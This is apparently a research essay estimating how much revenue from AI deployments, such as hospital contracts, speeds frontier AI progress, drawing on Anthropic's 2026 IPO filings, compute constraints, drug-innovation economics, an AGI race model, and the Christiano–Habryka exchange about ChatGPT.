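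Hood also told analysts to expect higher spending in the first half of 2027, partly because of the cost of memory and storage. That part of the increase won't add to Microsoft's computing power.

### Signs that money is running short

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures that Finance.ua relayed. Fitzgerald's total is over $210 billion, mostly because he included equipment that Amazon acquired through finance leases.

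Of the four companies, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are now spending more than they take in. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over from operations after paying for investments, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to negative $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. By Fitzgerald's count, the four together generated $62 billion in free cash flow over the past twelve months, 70% less than in the twelve months before.

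They are turning to investors to cover the difference. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion with backing from chip makers. Microsoft, which had avoided borrowing to pay for AI infrastructure, issued $25 billion of bonds, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), citing The Verge. Together, these sums would pay for about a quarter of the four companies' capex.

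Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported its results, their worst day ever. But Alphabet had also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, and growth in its search business had slowed from 17% to 12%, which weakens the fall as evidence of a finance limit. Investors may have been reacting more to the search figures than to the data centre spending. Alphabet kept its spending plan for the year and told analysts to expect a significant increase in 2027. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more".

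As of November 2026, none of the four had reached a finance limit or cut its plans because it couldn't find the money. Their cash flow shows how quickly they are approaching that limit.

Smaller builders may already be struggling to borrow. In late October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centres, and he predicted that many neoclouds would fail. Musk is not neutral, because he runs SpaceX, which competes with neoclouds for tenants, but the fall in neocloud shares fits his claim. Meanwhile, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available, in a week when technology shares were falling. So a neocloud with one data centre probably had trouble raising money in the same month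 that the developer wanting to rent it could raise plenty.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic owns very little hardware. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. The newsletter also notes that the tenant's promise to pay allows the owners of the data centres to raise finance. Customer revenue can therefore lead indirectly to new capacity, because a lender deciding whether to fund a data centre for Anthropic cares whether Anthropic will still be able to pay the rent in 2031, and its customers' spending is the best available evidence.

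How much has it promised? Journalists who read the October prospectus came up with totals hundreds of billions of dollars apart, because Anthropic had left its own total blank and they added up different contracts:

- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing from six suppliers, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX.
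- Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in seven contracts. Adding Broadcom's leases of Google-designed chips, about $161 billion, to Kahn's six suppliers gives $637 billion, so this is presumably the same list plus Broadcom.
- Tom's Hardware added an AMD deal of about $20 billion and an estimated $125–150 billion of capacity due between 2028 and 2031, and reached $782–807 billion.
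- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, started from $417 billion of agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 and added the same $125–150 billion, for a total of $542–567 billion.

The totals also combine minimum payments from some contracts, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines, with the SpaceX figure, which is a maximum. For this reason, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned against treating MarketWatch's $807 billion estimate as a fixed liability.

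A week later Anthropic filled in the blank with a total of $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The total covers everything the company had signed by the time of the filing, including deals that the first version didn't describe. About $213.8 billion of it is conditional, because either someone has a right to cancel or the supplier must first secure finance, facilities or permits. That leaves about $682 billion of firmer commitments.

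Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The total commitment is about thirteen times that, but the payments run until 2045, so this ratio says little about whether the company can afford them. The nearer payments are more informative:

| Period | Amount due | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | About one year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and less than half of the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit |
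| October 2026 to December 2030 | $447.5 billion | About $105 billion a year, or roughly 1.5 times revenue at the third-quarter rate |

Anthropic already has enough money to pay for everything it has ordered for the next year, even without the proceeds of its share sale, so an extra $10 million from a hospital network won't get it any chips sooner. Extra revenue could matter more over the period up to 2030, because the company has ordered more than its present revenue would cover. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and most of its customers pay by usage and can leave at short notice. By Kahn's account, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June.

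Anthropic has been offering discounts to large customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum payment. Guaranteed payments are easier to borrow against than forecasts of usage, so anyone who wants to keep a deployment's effect on capacity small might avoid such contracts. One hospital's contract surely has only a tiny effect on a lender's decision, but the hospital would lose only the discount by avoiding it.

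### The squeeze comes first

Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months before using it, and told investors that its capacity "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". It served customers in the first half of 2026 mostly with chips it had ordered in 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it became. A customer who arrives today therefore uses capacity that was already planned, whether or not the plan anticipated that customer.

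Suppose the hypothetical $10 million hospital contract begins unexpectedly in January 2027. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the hospitals would need about $1.5 million of compute a year. Until new capacity arrives, Anthropic can get this compute by slowing responses or tightening limits for other customers, cutting free use, renting chips at short notice, or taking it from research and training.

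If all of this computing came from research and training, the loss would be about 0.012% of what Anthropic was spending on them at its first-half rate, or about 65 minutes of research computing a year. The contract could therefore slow the developer by up to about an hour in its first year or so. The crude revenue-share calculation at the start happened to give a speed-up of the same size for this contract.

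Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether research gets less computing power when customer demand grows. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but doesn't disclose how it divides that compute among them, so the claims below about the division are inferences.

Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source who spoke to Axios. This suggests that customers get the chips first during the working day and training uses what is left. If so, a hospital query at 11 a.m. competes with other customers, who may already be up against their usage limits, while a batch of scans processed at 3 a.m. competes with training. Running deployments off-peak, though it seems more considerate, would therefore do more to slow the next model.

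In Tom's Hardware's comparison of the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the share of Anthropic's compute that went to paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, while spending on research, training and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Research therefore does not seem to have borne most of any rationing that year. The share fell partly because models became cheaper to run, but Tom's Hardware also suggested that the shortage itself had held serving costs down. Anthropic may have turned customers away to protect research. In that case, a new customer mostly displaces other customers, and the effect on training is much smaller than 65 minutes.

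After 12 to 18 months the effect of extra demand can reverse, because the developer can order more capacity in response. But the developer bases its orders on a forecast, which may already include a given contract. If Anthropic's planners assumed in 2026 that hospitals would spend $500 million on Claude in 2027, then the chips for that demand are already on order, and a $10 million contract that counts toward the $500 million adds nothing. The contract matters only when the planners revise the forecast, and they are likely to give it more weight if hospitals have spent more than expected. Total hospital spending can change the forecast even though no single contract does.

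Forecasts of demand for compute can be badly wrong. Dario Amodei has described the future need for compute as a "cone of uncertainty", and Axios quoted him as saying that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt a company if demand fell short. This fear makes developers order less than they would if they were sure of demand. A deployment that makes future revenue more certain could therefore have a larger effect on orders than its size suggests, though how much larger is unknown.

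If Anthropic can't get more chips in 2027, it can save the hospital's $10 million (less the cost of serving it) and spend the money in 2029, when chips may be available and cash may be tight. Saturation then delays the effect of the money but doesn't remove it. It removes the effect only if the developer never becomes short of cash, or if the important capability arrives before the money can speed it up. It is therefore reasonable to ignore money that buys nothing until 2029 if you think the next two years will be decisive, but not if you expect the race to last until 2040.

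### How to tell which limit holds

The price customers pay for a model is a poor guide to whether supply has caught up with demand, because prices can fall while every chip remains busy if each answer needs less compute. Anthropic's price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, which Nolan linked to possible pressure from competitors. Tom's Hardware also reported that a newer model, Opus 5.5, had cut the cost of a task by about 40% through lower prices and better efficiency, so the price reductions alone don't show that supply had caught up.

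Slower revenue growth is ambiguous too. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) raised the possibility that demand for Claude was nearing its ceiling, in which case the company could struggle to pay for the compute it had ordered. Anthropic may instead have lacked the chips to serve more customers. It was renting expensive compute throughout the quarter, which favours the second explanation, at least in part.

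Better indicators are closer to the chips themselves:

- The premium for renting chips at short notice. A high premium over multi-year contracts means that supply is tight. If it disappears, or if sellers begin to offer discounts, supply has loosened.
- Limits on existing customers. Usage caps, waiting lists and price rises on an unchanged product are signs of a physical shortage, especially when several developers impose them together. If only one does, customers can go elsewhere.
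- The reason that a company gives for spending less than planned. Microsoft blamed late deliveries. If a large cloud company cuts its plans because borrowing has become too expensive, finance has become the limit.
- Cancelled orders. A supplier who loses a contract because it can't raise a loan is evidence of a finance limit. A buyer who cancels because it has nothing to run on the machines is evidence of weak demand.

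In a third situation, demand is weak and machines stand idle, so extra use would displace nothing and require no new capacity. A deployment could still affect the race. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers most of the minimum payments, and it could run research on the idle machines for as long as it could pay for them. Revenue from new customers would help it do so. If a developer is close to cancelling a large order, revenue that prevents the cancellation could be worth more per dollar than at any other time.

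The industry seemed short of physical capacity in late November 2026, since chips cost more at short notice, Microsoft's deliveries were late, and Anthropic expected to rent more. The limit may shift towards finance from late 2027. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as suppliers' finance, and only about $4.3 billion of that falls due before October 2027. Investors were also becoming less patient with the cost of data centres, as Moran (2026) noted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

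Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX will provide an early test of whether compute is still scarce. They cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors assumes this is the first compute Anthropic would give up. If Anthropic keeps paying through the summer, compute is probably still scarce. If it gives notice, the reason will matter, because it may have received cheaper chips from its other suppliers or found fewer customers than it expected.

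## How much extra revenue reaches frontier training?

Even when a developer can buy more chips, only part of a customer's payment goes towards them. Some of the money would have reached the developer anyway, some pays for answering the customer's questions, and some goes to the cloud company that brokered the sale. The developer may save the rest. If it spends the rest on research, the money adds to a budget of billions of dollars, where each extra dollar probably buys a little less progress than the one before.

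All of these losses fit into one calculation. Let $G$ be the revenue that a deployment brings a developer in a year, and $a$ the fraction of it that customers would have paid the same developer anyway. Let $m$ be the pass-through, which here means what is left of a dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Let $k$ be the share of the remainder that the developer puts into research and training, and $R$ its yearly research budget. The deployment raises the research budget by the proportion

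$$b = \frac{G\,(1-a)\,m\,k}{R}$$

and raises the speed of progress by

$$(1+b)^{\lambda} - 1$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the elasticity of speed with respect to research spending. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the budget doubles the speed. At $\lambda = 0.5$, speed grows with the square root of spending, so doubling the budget raises speed by 41%. The calculations below assume $\lambda = 0.5$, but nobody seems to have measured it at a frontier developer.

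### A $100 million health application

Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough estimate of $m$ and $R$. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of 2026 the company kept about 66 cents of each revenue dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. It also estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the same period, or at least $11.86 billion a year. The table assumes that none of the revenue would have come anyway ($a = 0$) and that everything left over goes to research ($k = 1$). Both assumptions raise the estimated effect.

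| Step | Application bringing $100 million a year | Applications bringing $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Left after serving, partner fees and marketing | $66 million | $6.6 billion |
| Rise in the research budget | 0.56% | 56% |
| Rise in speed, if speed grows with the square root of spending | 0.28% | 25% |
| Progress gained in a year | about 1 day | about 3 months |

An application that paid Anthropic $100 million a year would be one of its larger customers. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* reports that only about 250 customers each brought in $10 million or more over the twelve months to September. The $10 billion in the right-hand column is nearly a third of Anthropic's revenue at its first-half rate, so it could only represent a whole industry's spending.

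A hundred times the revenue gives about ninety times the speed-up, so the square root does little to make large sums harmless. Its main effect is to cut a small contract's speed-up from about two days to one.

The day in the table is a day of Anthropic's progress. If another developer is ahead, gaining that day mostly narrows Anthropic's gap with that developer, which affects race intensity more than race speed.

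The research budget in the table is also too small, because it covers only computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same holds at Anthropic, its full research budget was closer to $18 billion a year, and the one-day figure falls to about 16 hours.

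Under the same ceiling assumptions, the hypothetical $10 million hospital contract adds about 2.4 hours a year. If 85% of its fees would have reached the developer anyway, as in the earlier note-taking example, it adds about 22 minutes.

These figures go out of date quickly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only about 2 cents of each dollar after the same deductions, and its research computing cost at least $1.2 billion. An extra $100 million a year would then have bought less than four hours of progress, even though the research budget was only a fifth as large. In 2025 it was probably right to conclude that customers' fees hardly funded research, but that conclusion doesn't carry over to 2026.

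### Why 66 cents may be the wrong number

The 66 cents is an average over all of Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic can keep much more or much less of each dollar from one additional customer. Serving took about 15 cents of the average dollar. Sales and marketing, which includes the cut that cloud platforms and resellers take, took about 19. If a hospital group signs directly with Anthropic, there is no reseller to pay and one contract doesn't require more advertising, so Anthropic might keep 85 cents of each dollar. If the group buys through a cloud company, that company takes its cut.

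Serving costs can change the figure further. Anthropic orders most of its computing long in advance and pays for it as it becomes available, whether or not customers use it, so an extra query costs almost nothing when chips are idle. When every chip is busy, an extra query displaces other work or requires Anthropic to rent chips at the higher short-term price. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. If all of that computing had served the new business, Anthropic would have kept about 8 cents of each additional dollar, before partner fees. The true figure is presumably higher, since research probably used some of the rented chips. But a customer who arrives during a shortage may well contribute much less than 66 cents per dollar.

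How the developer uses the remainder is less certain. Anthropic had roughly $10.7 billion left from its first-half revenue after serving, partner fees and marketing, and its research computing cost about 55% of that amount. If the same share of any extra money left after those costs goes to research computing, the one day in the table becomes about 13 hours. The effect may be much smaller, because Anthropic already has more cash than it can turn into chips in the short run, or larger, if growing revenue attracts investors.

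Cunningham and colleagues write that developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, not on current revenue. This fits Anthropic's orders for the years to 2030 better than it fits its recent spending. The company's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, according to International Business Times UK, so revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs. The $80.7 billion net loss in the same accounts came mostly from charges linked to Anthropic's rising valuation, which did not use a matching amount of cash. For a company in that position, customers' fees pay for a large part of research, even if no single fee decides how much research it does.

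### Which input matters most

For a small deployment, halving any one of the pass-through, the share put into research or the elasticity halves the result, and so does doubling the research budget. All four inputs therefore have equal weight in the formula, but some are more uncertain than others. The next table starts from the $100 million example and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Progress gained in a year |
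|---|---|---|
| Revenue that would have come anyway | 85% to none | 0.15 to 1 day |
| Left from each dollar | 8 to 85 cents | 0.12 to 1.3 days |
| Share of the remainder put into research | none to all | 0 to 1 day |
| Yearly research budget | $59 billion to $11.9 billion | 0.2 to 1 day |
| Elasticity of speed to spending | 0.25 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 days |

The $59 billion is what Anthropic would spend if its research computing grew fivefold in another year, as it did between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The range for the elasticity is a guess.

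The share put into research has the widest range and is the input an outsider knows least about. It could be zero for a developer that has cash but no chips to buy. A vendor can't see the developer's accounts, but she can find out what her customers would have bought instead, and that alone can shrink the estimate sixfold. If half the revenue would have come anyway, 50 cents of each additional dollar passes through, and 55% of that goes to research, $100 million a year buys about five hours. That seems a reasonable central guess for 2026, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

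The elasticity matters more for large sums. An extra $10 billion of revenue increases speed by 12% if the elasticity is 0.25 and by 56% if it is 1.

### Does research follow the market?

The chain traces how cash reaches training, but companies also do research because they expect to sell the result. A developer that already has enough cash might still spend more on its next model if hospitals showed they would pay for it. Economists have studied this response most closely in the drug industry, where regulators record each new product and outside events sometimes change the size of a market.

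*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used the ageing of the American baby boomers, which shrank the market for drugs that young people use relative to the market for drugs of middle age, for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. A 1% larger potential market was associated with roughly 4 to 6% more new drugs in that category. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) looked at American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, such as a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. It estimated that an extra dollar of expected yearly revenue from a vaccine led companies to invest about 6 cents more in research on vaccines for that disease. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and found that a 1% larger market led to only 0.23% more new drugs, which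 implies that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to produce one more new drug.

An extra $100 million is 0.31% of Anthropic's revenue at its first-half rate. Read straight across, the 2004 drug-entry estimate would make that worth 4 to 7 days of progress a year, and the 2015 estimate about 6 hours. Six cents of research per dollar, put through the square root, gives about 2 hours. The range is so wide that the drug studies can't settle whether the chain's estimate is right. There are also several reasons to distrust the translation:

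- The drug studies compare categories of disease. Some of the extra heart drugs may exist because companies moved researchers away from other illnesses, so research as a whole grew by less. A frontier developer mostly trains one general model for all its customers, and hospital revenue has no separate research programme to enlarge.
- A new drug is an event that one can count. The number of drugs in a category is not the same kind of thing as the date at which a model reaches a given capability.
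- Anthropic spent at least 36 cents of each revenue dollar on research computing in the first half of 2026, six times the vaccine figure. AI developers invest ahead of their revenue because they expect the winner to earn far more later. The prospect of a hospital contract adds little to an incentive of that size.
- Drug companies could hire more chemists. AI developers in 2026 were waiting for chips and electricity.

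The first and third reasons suggest that the effect in AI is smaller than the older drug estimate implies. AI developers' large research budgets suggest that it is larger than the vaccine estimate implies, since a company that usually spends a third of its revenue on research may spend a third of any extra revenue the same way. The drug studies are most useful as evidence against the idea that a company with enough cash won't respond to extra demand at all, because a larger market raises the reward for research whether or not the company needs the money.

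### What another research dollar buys

AI research has diminishing returns partly because people try the most promising ideas first. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR called the figure very uncertain, and most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

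If that price held at any scale, the health application's $66 million would buy more than 26,000 improvements of 1%, which would compound to a speed-up factor with over a hundred digits. The price can't hold at that scale because it is what people paid for the ideas they found, and there aren't 26,000 more like them.

Cunningham and colleagues model this exhaustion of ideas. In a simplified form, their equation is

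$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level takes half as much computing. The term $\dot{A}$ is how fast $A$ improves, and $R$ now stands for research effort, or research spending adjusted for changes in the price of chips and staff. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate of $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. For that rate to stay constant, efficiency must grow $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as effort.

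Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research and estimate it at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort appear to have tripled each year. They had no data on how developers divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, so their figure for the growth in effort is partly an assumption. Another estimate they cite is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make the return about 2.

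A return of 1 is compatible with $\lambda = 1$, where speed rises in proportion to spending, but it is equally compatible with $\lambda = 0.5$ if $\beta$ is also 0.5. The return describes how far ahead a larger budget eventually puts a developer, not how much faster the developer moves in the first year.

The eventual lead doesn't depend on diminishing returns, provided budgets keep growing at a steady rate. Suppose the health application grows along with Anthropic's research effort, so that it always adds 0.56%. Effort that triples every year grows by 0.56% in about 44 hours. The application therefore keeps Anthropic's budget about 44 hours ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and the lead can never exceed that. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, the lead would be about 0.8 days after one year, 1.2 days after two and 1.7 days after five. The estimate of a day a year is therefore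 right only at the beginning. Over five years, the simple square-root calculation gives about five days, nearly three times the 1.7 days above.

If the application stays at $100 million a year while the budget triples, it adds proportionally less to the budget each year. Anthropic's lead then peaks at about 11 hours after 15 months and shrinks afterwards, because without the application the company would have had more easy ideas left to find.

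In the $10 billion case, the speedup is at most the time research effort takes to grow by 56%, or nearly five months. A speedup that long would not be negligible.

The ceiling is higher if budgets grow more slowly. If research effort grew by only 20% a year, it would take 11 days to grow by 0.56%, so the application could eventually put Anthropic 11 days ahead. Revenue from customers therefore matters more when investors become cautious, which is also when a lack of cash is most likely to limit chip orders.

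### When progress pays for more progress

The 44-hour ceiling takes the growth of the budget as given. But a better model sells better, and the sales pay for more computing, which makes the next model better still. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic feedback loops in their model, and think these loops already operate inside individual companies. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% rise in capability brings in enough revenue to pay for computing that adds another 0.3% of capability, the loop has a strength of 0.3. After all the rounds, the original push grows to $1/(1-0.3)$, or about 1.4 times its size. At a strength of 0.9 it would grow tenfold. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual strength, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their numerical calculation, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slow.

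Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate for a faster loop, in which AI systems help with AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would begin to accelerate without extra people or chips if each additional point on the index raised research effort by 15%. Anthropic's engineers have said that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Claude gained from early 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, this comes to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also think the effect of each point is rising.

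If the loop passes the threshold, a lead of a given length would mean a larger difference in capability, because more progress would happen each day. A deployment that pays a developer to make its models better at programming, as software defence does, is likely to strengthen this loop more than a hospital's note-taking software that brings in the same revenue. The chain doesn't account for this difference because it treats all revenue alike.

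### Money that buys safety as well as speed

The chain also counts all research money as spending on speed, although some of it pays for making systems safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

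In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier. The likely reason is that a larger budget gives a firm no motive to cut its spending on speed. If it put the whole increase into safety, each extra dollar would do less good than the one before, while a dollar spent on speed would still improve its chance of winning, so it spends some of the increase on speed. Its rivals do the same, and the whole field speeds up.

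The effect on danger depends on how many firms are racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size, which seems to mean a number of competing firms, whereas in the drug studies market size means the amount that customers spend. Below the critical size, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it firms race even though AGI is a bad bet for each of them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would cost every firm 100, and there is a 10% chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. With five equal firms, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 90% chance that the prize arrives, so its expected prize is 18. Subtracting the expected loss of 10 leaves it 8 ahead. With ten firms, the expected prize falls to 9 and each firm ends up 1 behind. A firm that drops out would be 10 behind, because it still bears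 the risk that the other nine create, so it stays in. In the economists' model, the risk also rises with the number of firms, because each one devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so the critical number of firms would be lower than in this example.

Firms race at a loss "because other firms are racing," Dziuda said in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

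In this model, more resources per firm reduce the chance that AGI is catastrophic when the number of firms is below the critical point, and increase it above that point. So revenue from a useful deployment could bring AGI forward and still make it safer, if there are few enough developers and they spend enough of the money on safety. We can't tell from the model which side of the critical point the real industry is on, since that point depends on how much each firm values winning and fears a catastrophe. The model is also theoretical, and it separates speed from safety more cleanly than real development does. For example, training an AI system to follow instructions reliably makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell.

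The result that more resources always bring AGI forward contradicts the saturation claim only if extra revenue counts as a resource. In the model, the resources that firms divide up are things they can use immediately. In late 2026, a developer with an extra $66 million could not always turn it into chips. As long as that is so, a customer's money adds nothing to the industry's total resources, and the model gives no reason to expect faster progress from it. Once suppliers can deliver more, the money counts as a resource and the saturation claim fails.

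Even with a fixed supply of chips, though, revenue can affect the race by changing how many firms share them. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same total among more firms makes the whole field faster and the outcome more dangerous, because each firm shifts towards speed. Suppose a fourth-placed developer is about to give up frontier training when a national health service signs a $2 billion contract with it, and the developer stays in the race with the chips it already has. With supply fixed, the chain would give the contract no effect on speed, but the three leading developers would have an extra rival. If the same contract went to the leader and the fourth developer left, its chips would pass to the others, and in this model the race would become slower and safer.

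## Does the deployment change what investors and rivals believe?

A deployment can also affect the race through people who never pay the developer. An investor might read that an AI system has matched a panel of radiologists and put money into companies that had nothing to do with it. A rival developer might read the same story and bring its own launch forward by three months. These effects make up the term $h$ in the equation for $\Delta t$.

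The best-documented example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It was free until 1 February 2023, so for two months it used OpenAI's computing power and brought in no fees. In that time it reached about 100 million users, and Google began moving staff to compete with it. In January 2023 a critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI.

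What investors learn from one product they would usually have learned from another a little later. The effect of a surprise therefore depends on how early the news comes as well as on how much money it moves. Let $\Delta I$ be the extra yearly investment that people make on learning the news, $T$ the number of years until they would have learned it anyway, and $f$ the share of the money that reaches frontier developers. The deployment then brings those developers an extra

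$$M = \Delta I \cdot T \cdot f$$

As an invented example, suppose a successful trial of an AI triage tool persuades investors to put another $2 billion a year into medical AI, and a fifth of that money reaches frontier developers. Without this trial, a competitor's would have persuaded them nine months later. $M$ is then $300 million. If the tool pays its developer $10 million a year in fees, the extra investment reaching frontier developers is forty times the fees over the same nine months.

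The formula covers only investors. A frightened rival may spend no extra money at all and simply test less.

### How ChatGPT came out when it did

OpenAI needed little new technology to make ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the release a "research preview" of existing technology, according to GeekWire's review of court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Programmers could already pay to use similar models, but ChatGPT let anyone type a question and get an answer.

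A rumour about a competitor seems to have decided when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research, according to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah. OpenAI's managers had at one point considered launching an assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters relied on four unnamed sources, so the details could be wrong, but its account explains the hurry better than anything OpenAI said at the time.

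Anthropic had not released its chatbot, but a rumour about it was enough to make OpenAI hurry. If OpenAI had waited until March, the public would have got its chatbot about fifteen weeks later, with a better model behind it. March was only one of the dates that managers considered, but it gives a specific date for comparing what happened with what might have happened without the rumour.

### Christiano and Habryka on the $10 billion

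The January 2023 dispute began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on RLHF until the start of 2021. He saw it as a first step towards getting more capable systems to do what people want. In a defence of that work, he addressed the objection that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems.

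Christiano replied that training with human feedback had so far had little effect on companies' income. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted human feedback anyway by the time it mattered more. He also argued that holding it back would make people underestimate AI for longer, so spending would rise more abruptly when they realized their mistake, leaving less time to study systems that were close to dangerous.

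Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model that OpenAI had offered since 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he credited most of that effect to human feedback. He also argued that others would not soon have done the same, because the only other developer with such a training system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

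Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy to try, and the public had not noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. People would have noticed sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to credit it with the full $10 billion.

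Christiano also objected that many factors could be credited for the level of AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the unexpected success of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. If each received credit on Habryka's scale, he said, the total would far exceed the variation there was to explain. He asked how much AI investment Habryka expected in 2023 and how much it could plausibly vary.

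Habryka put the total at $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that it varied by about 50% between years and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. He thought this share was reasonable for what he considered by far the most successful AI product to date.

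This settled much of the disagreement, because Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. An extra $10 billion on top of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He guessed that such an increase in total investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

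The square-root rule from the revenue calculation gives a similar answer. Raising research spending by 2–5% for a year raises speed by about 1–2.5%, which adds four to nine days of progress over the year.

Christiano also found a flaw in his own arithmetic objection. Independent causes partly cancel, so their combined effect is usually smaller than the sum of their individual effects. If AI investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion up or down, because the squares of the effects add up to the square of the total. The objection still limits how many causes can have $10 billion effects, but it doesn't show that the effect attributed to ChatGPT was too large.

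Habryka still expected a bigger loss of time. He had earlier guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on building it. He thought ChatGPT had attracted an unusual amount of direct spending, so he multiplied Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five, which gives three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and thought the money would probably raise total investment, which brought his total to 8–16 weeks. When a report in February put ChatGPT at 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

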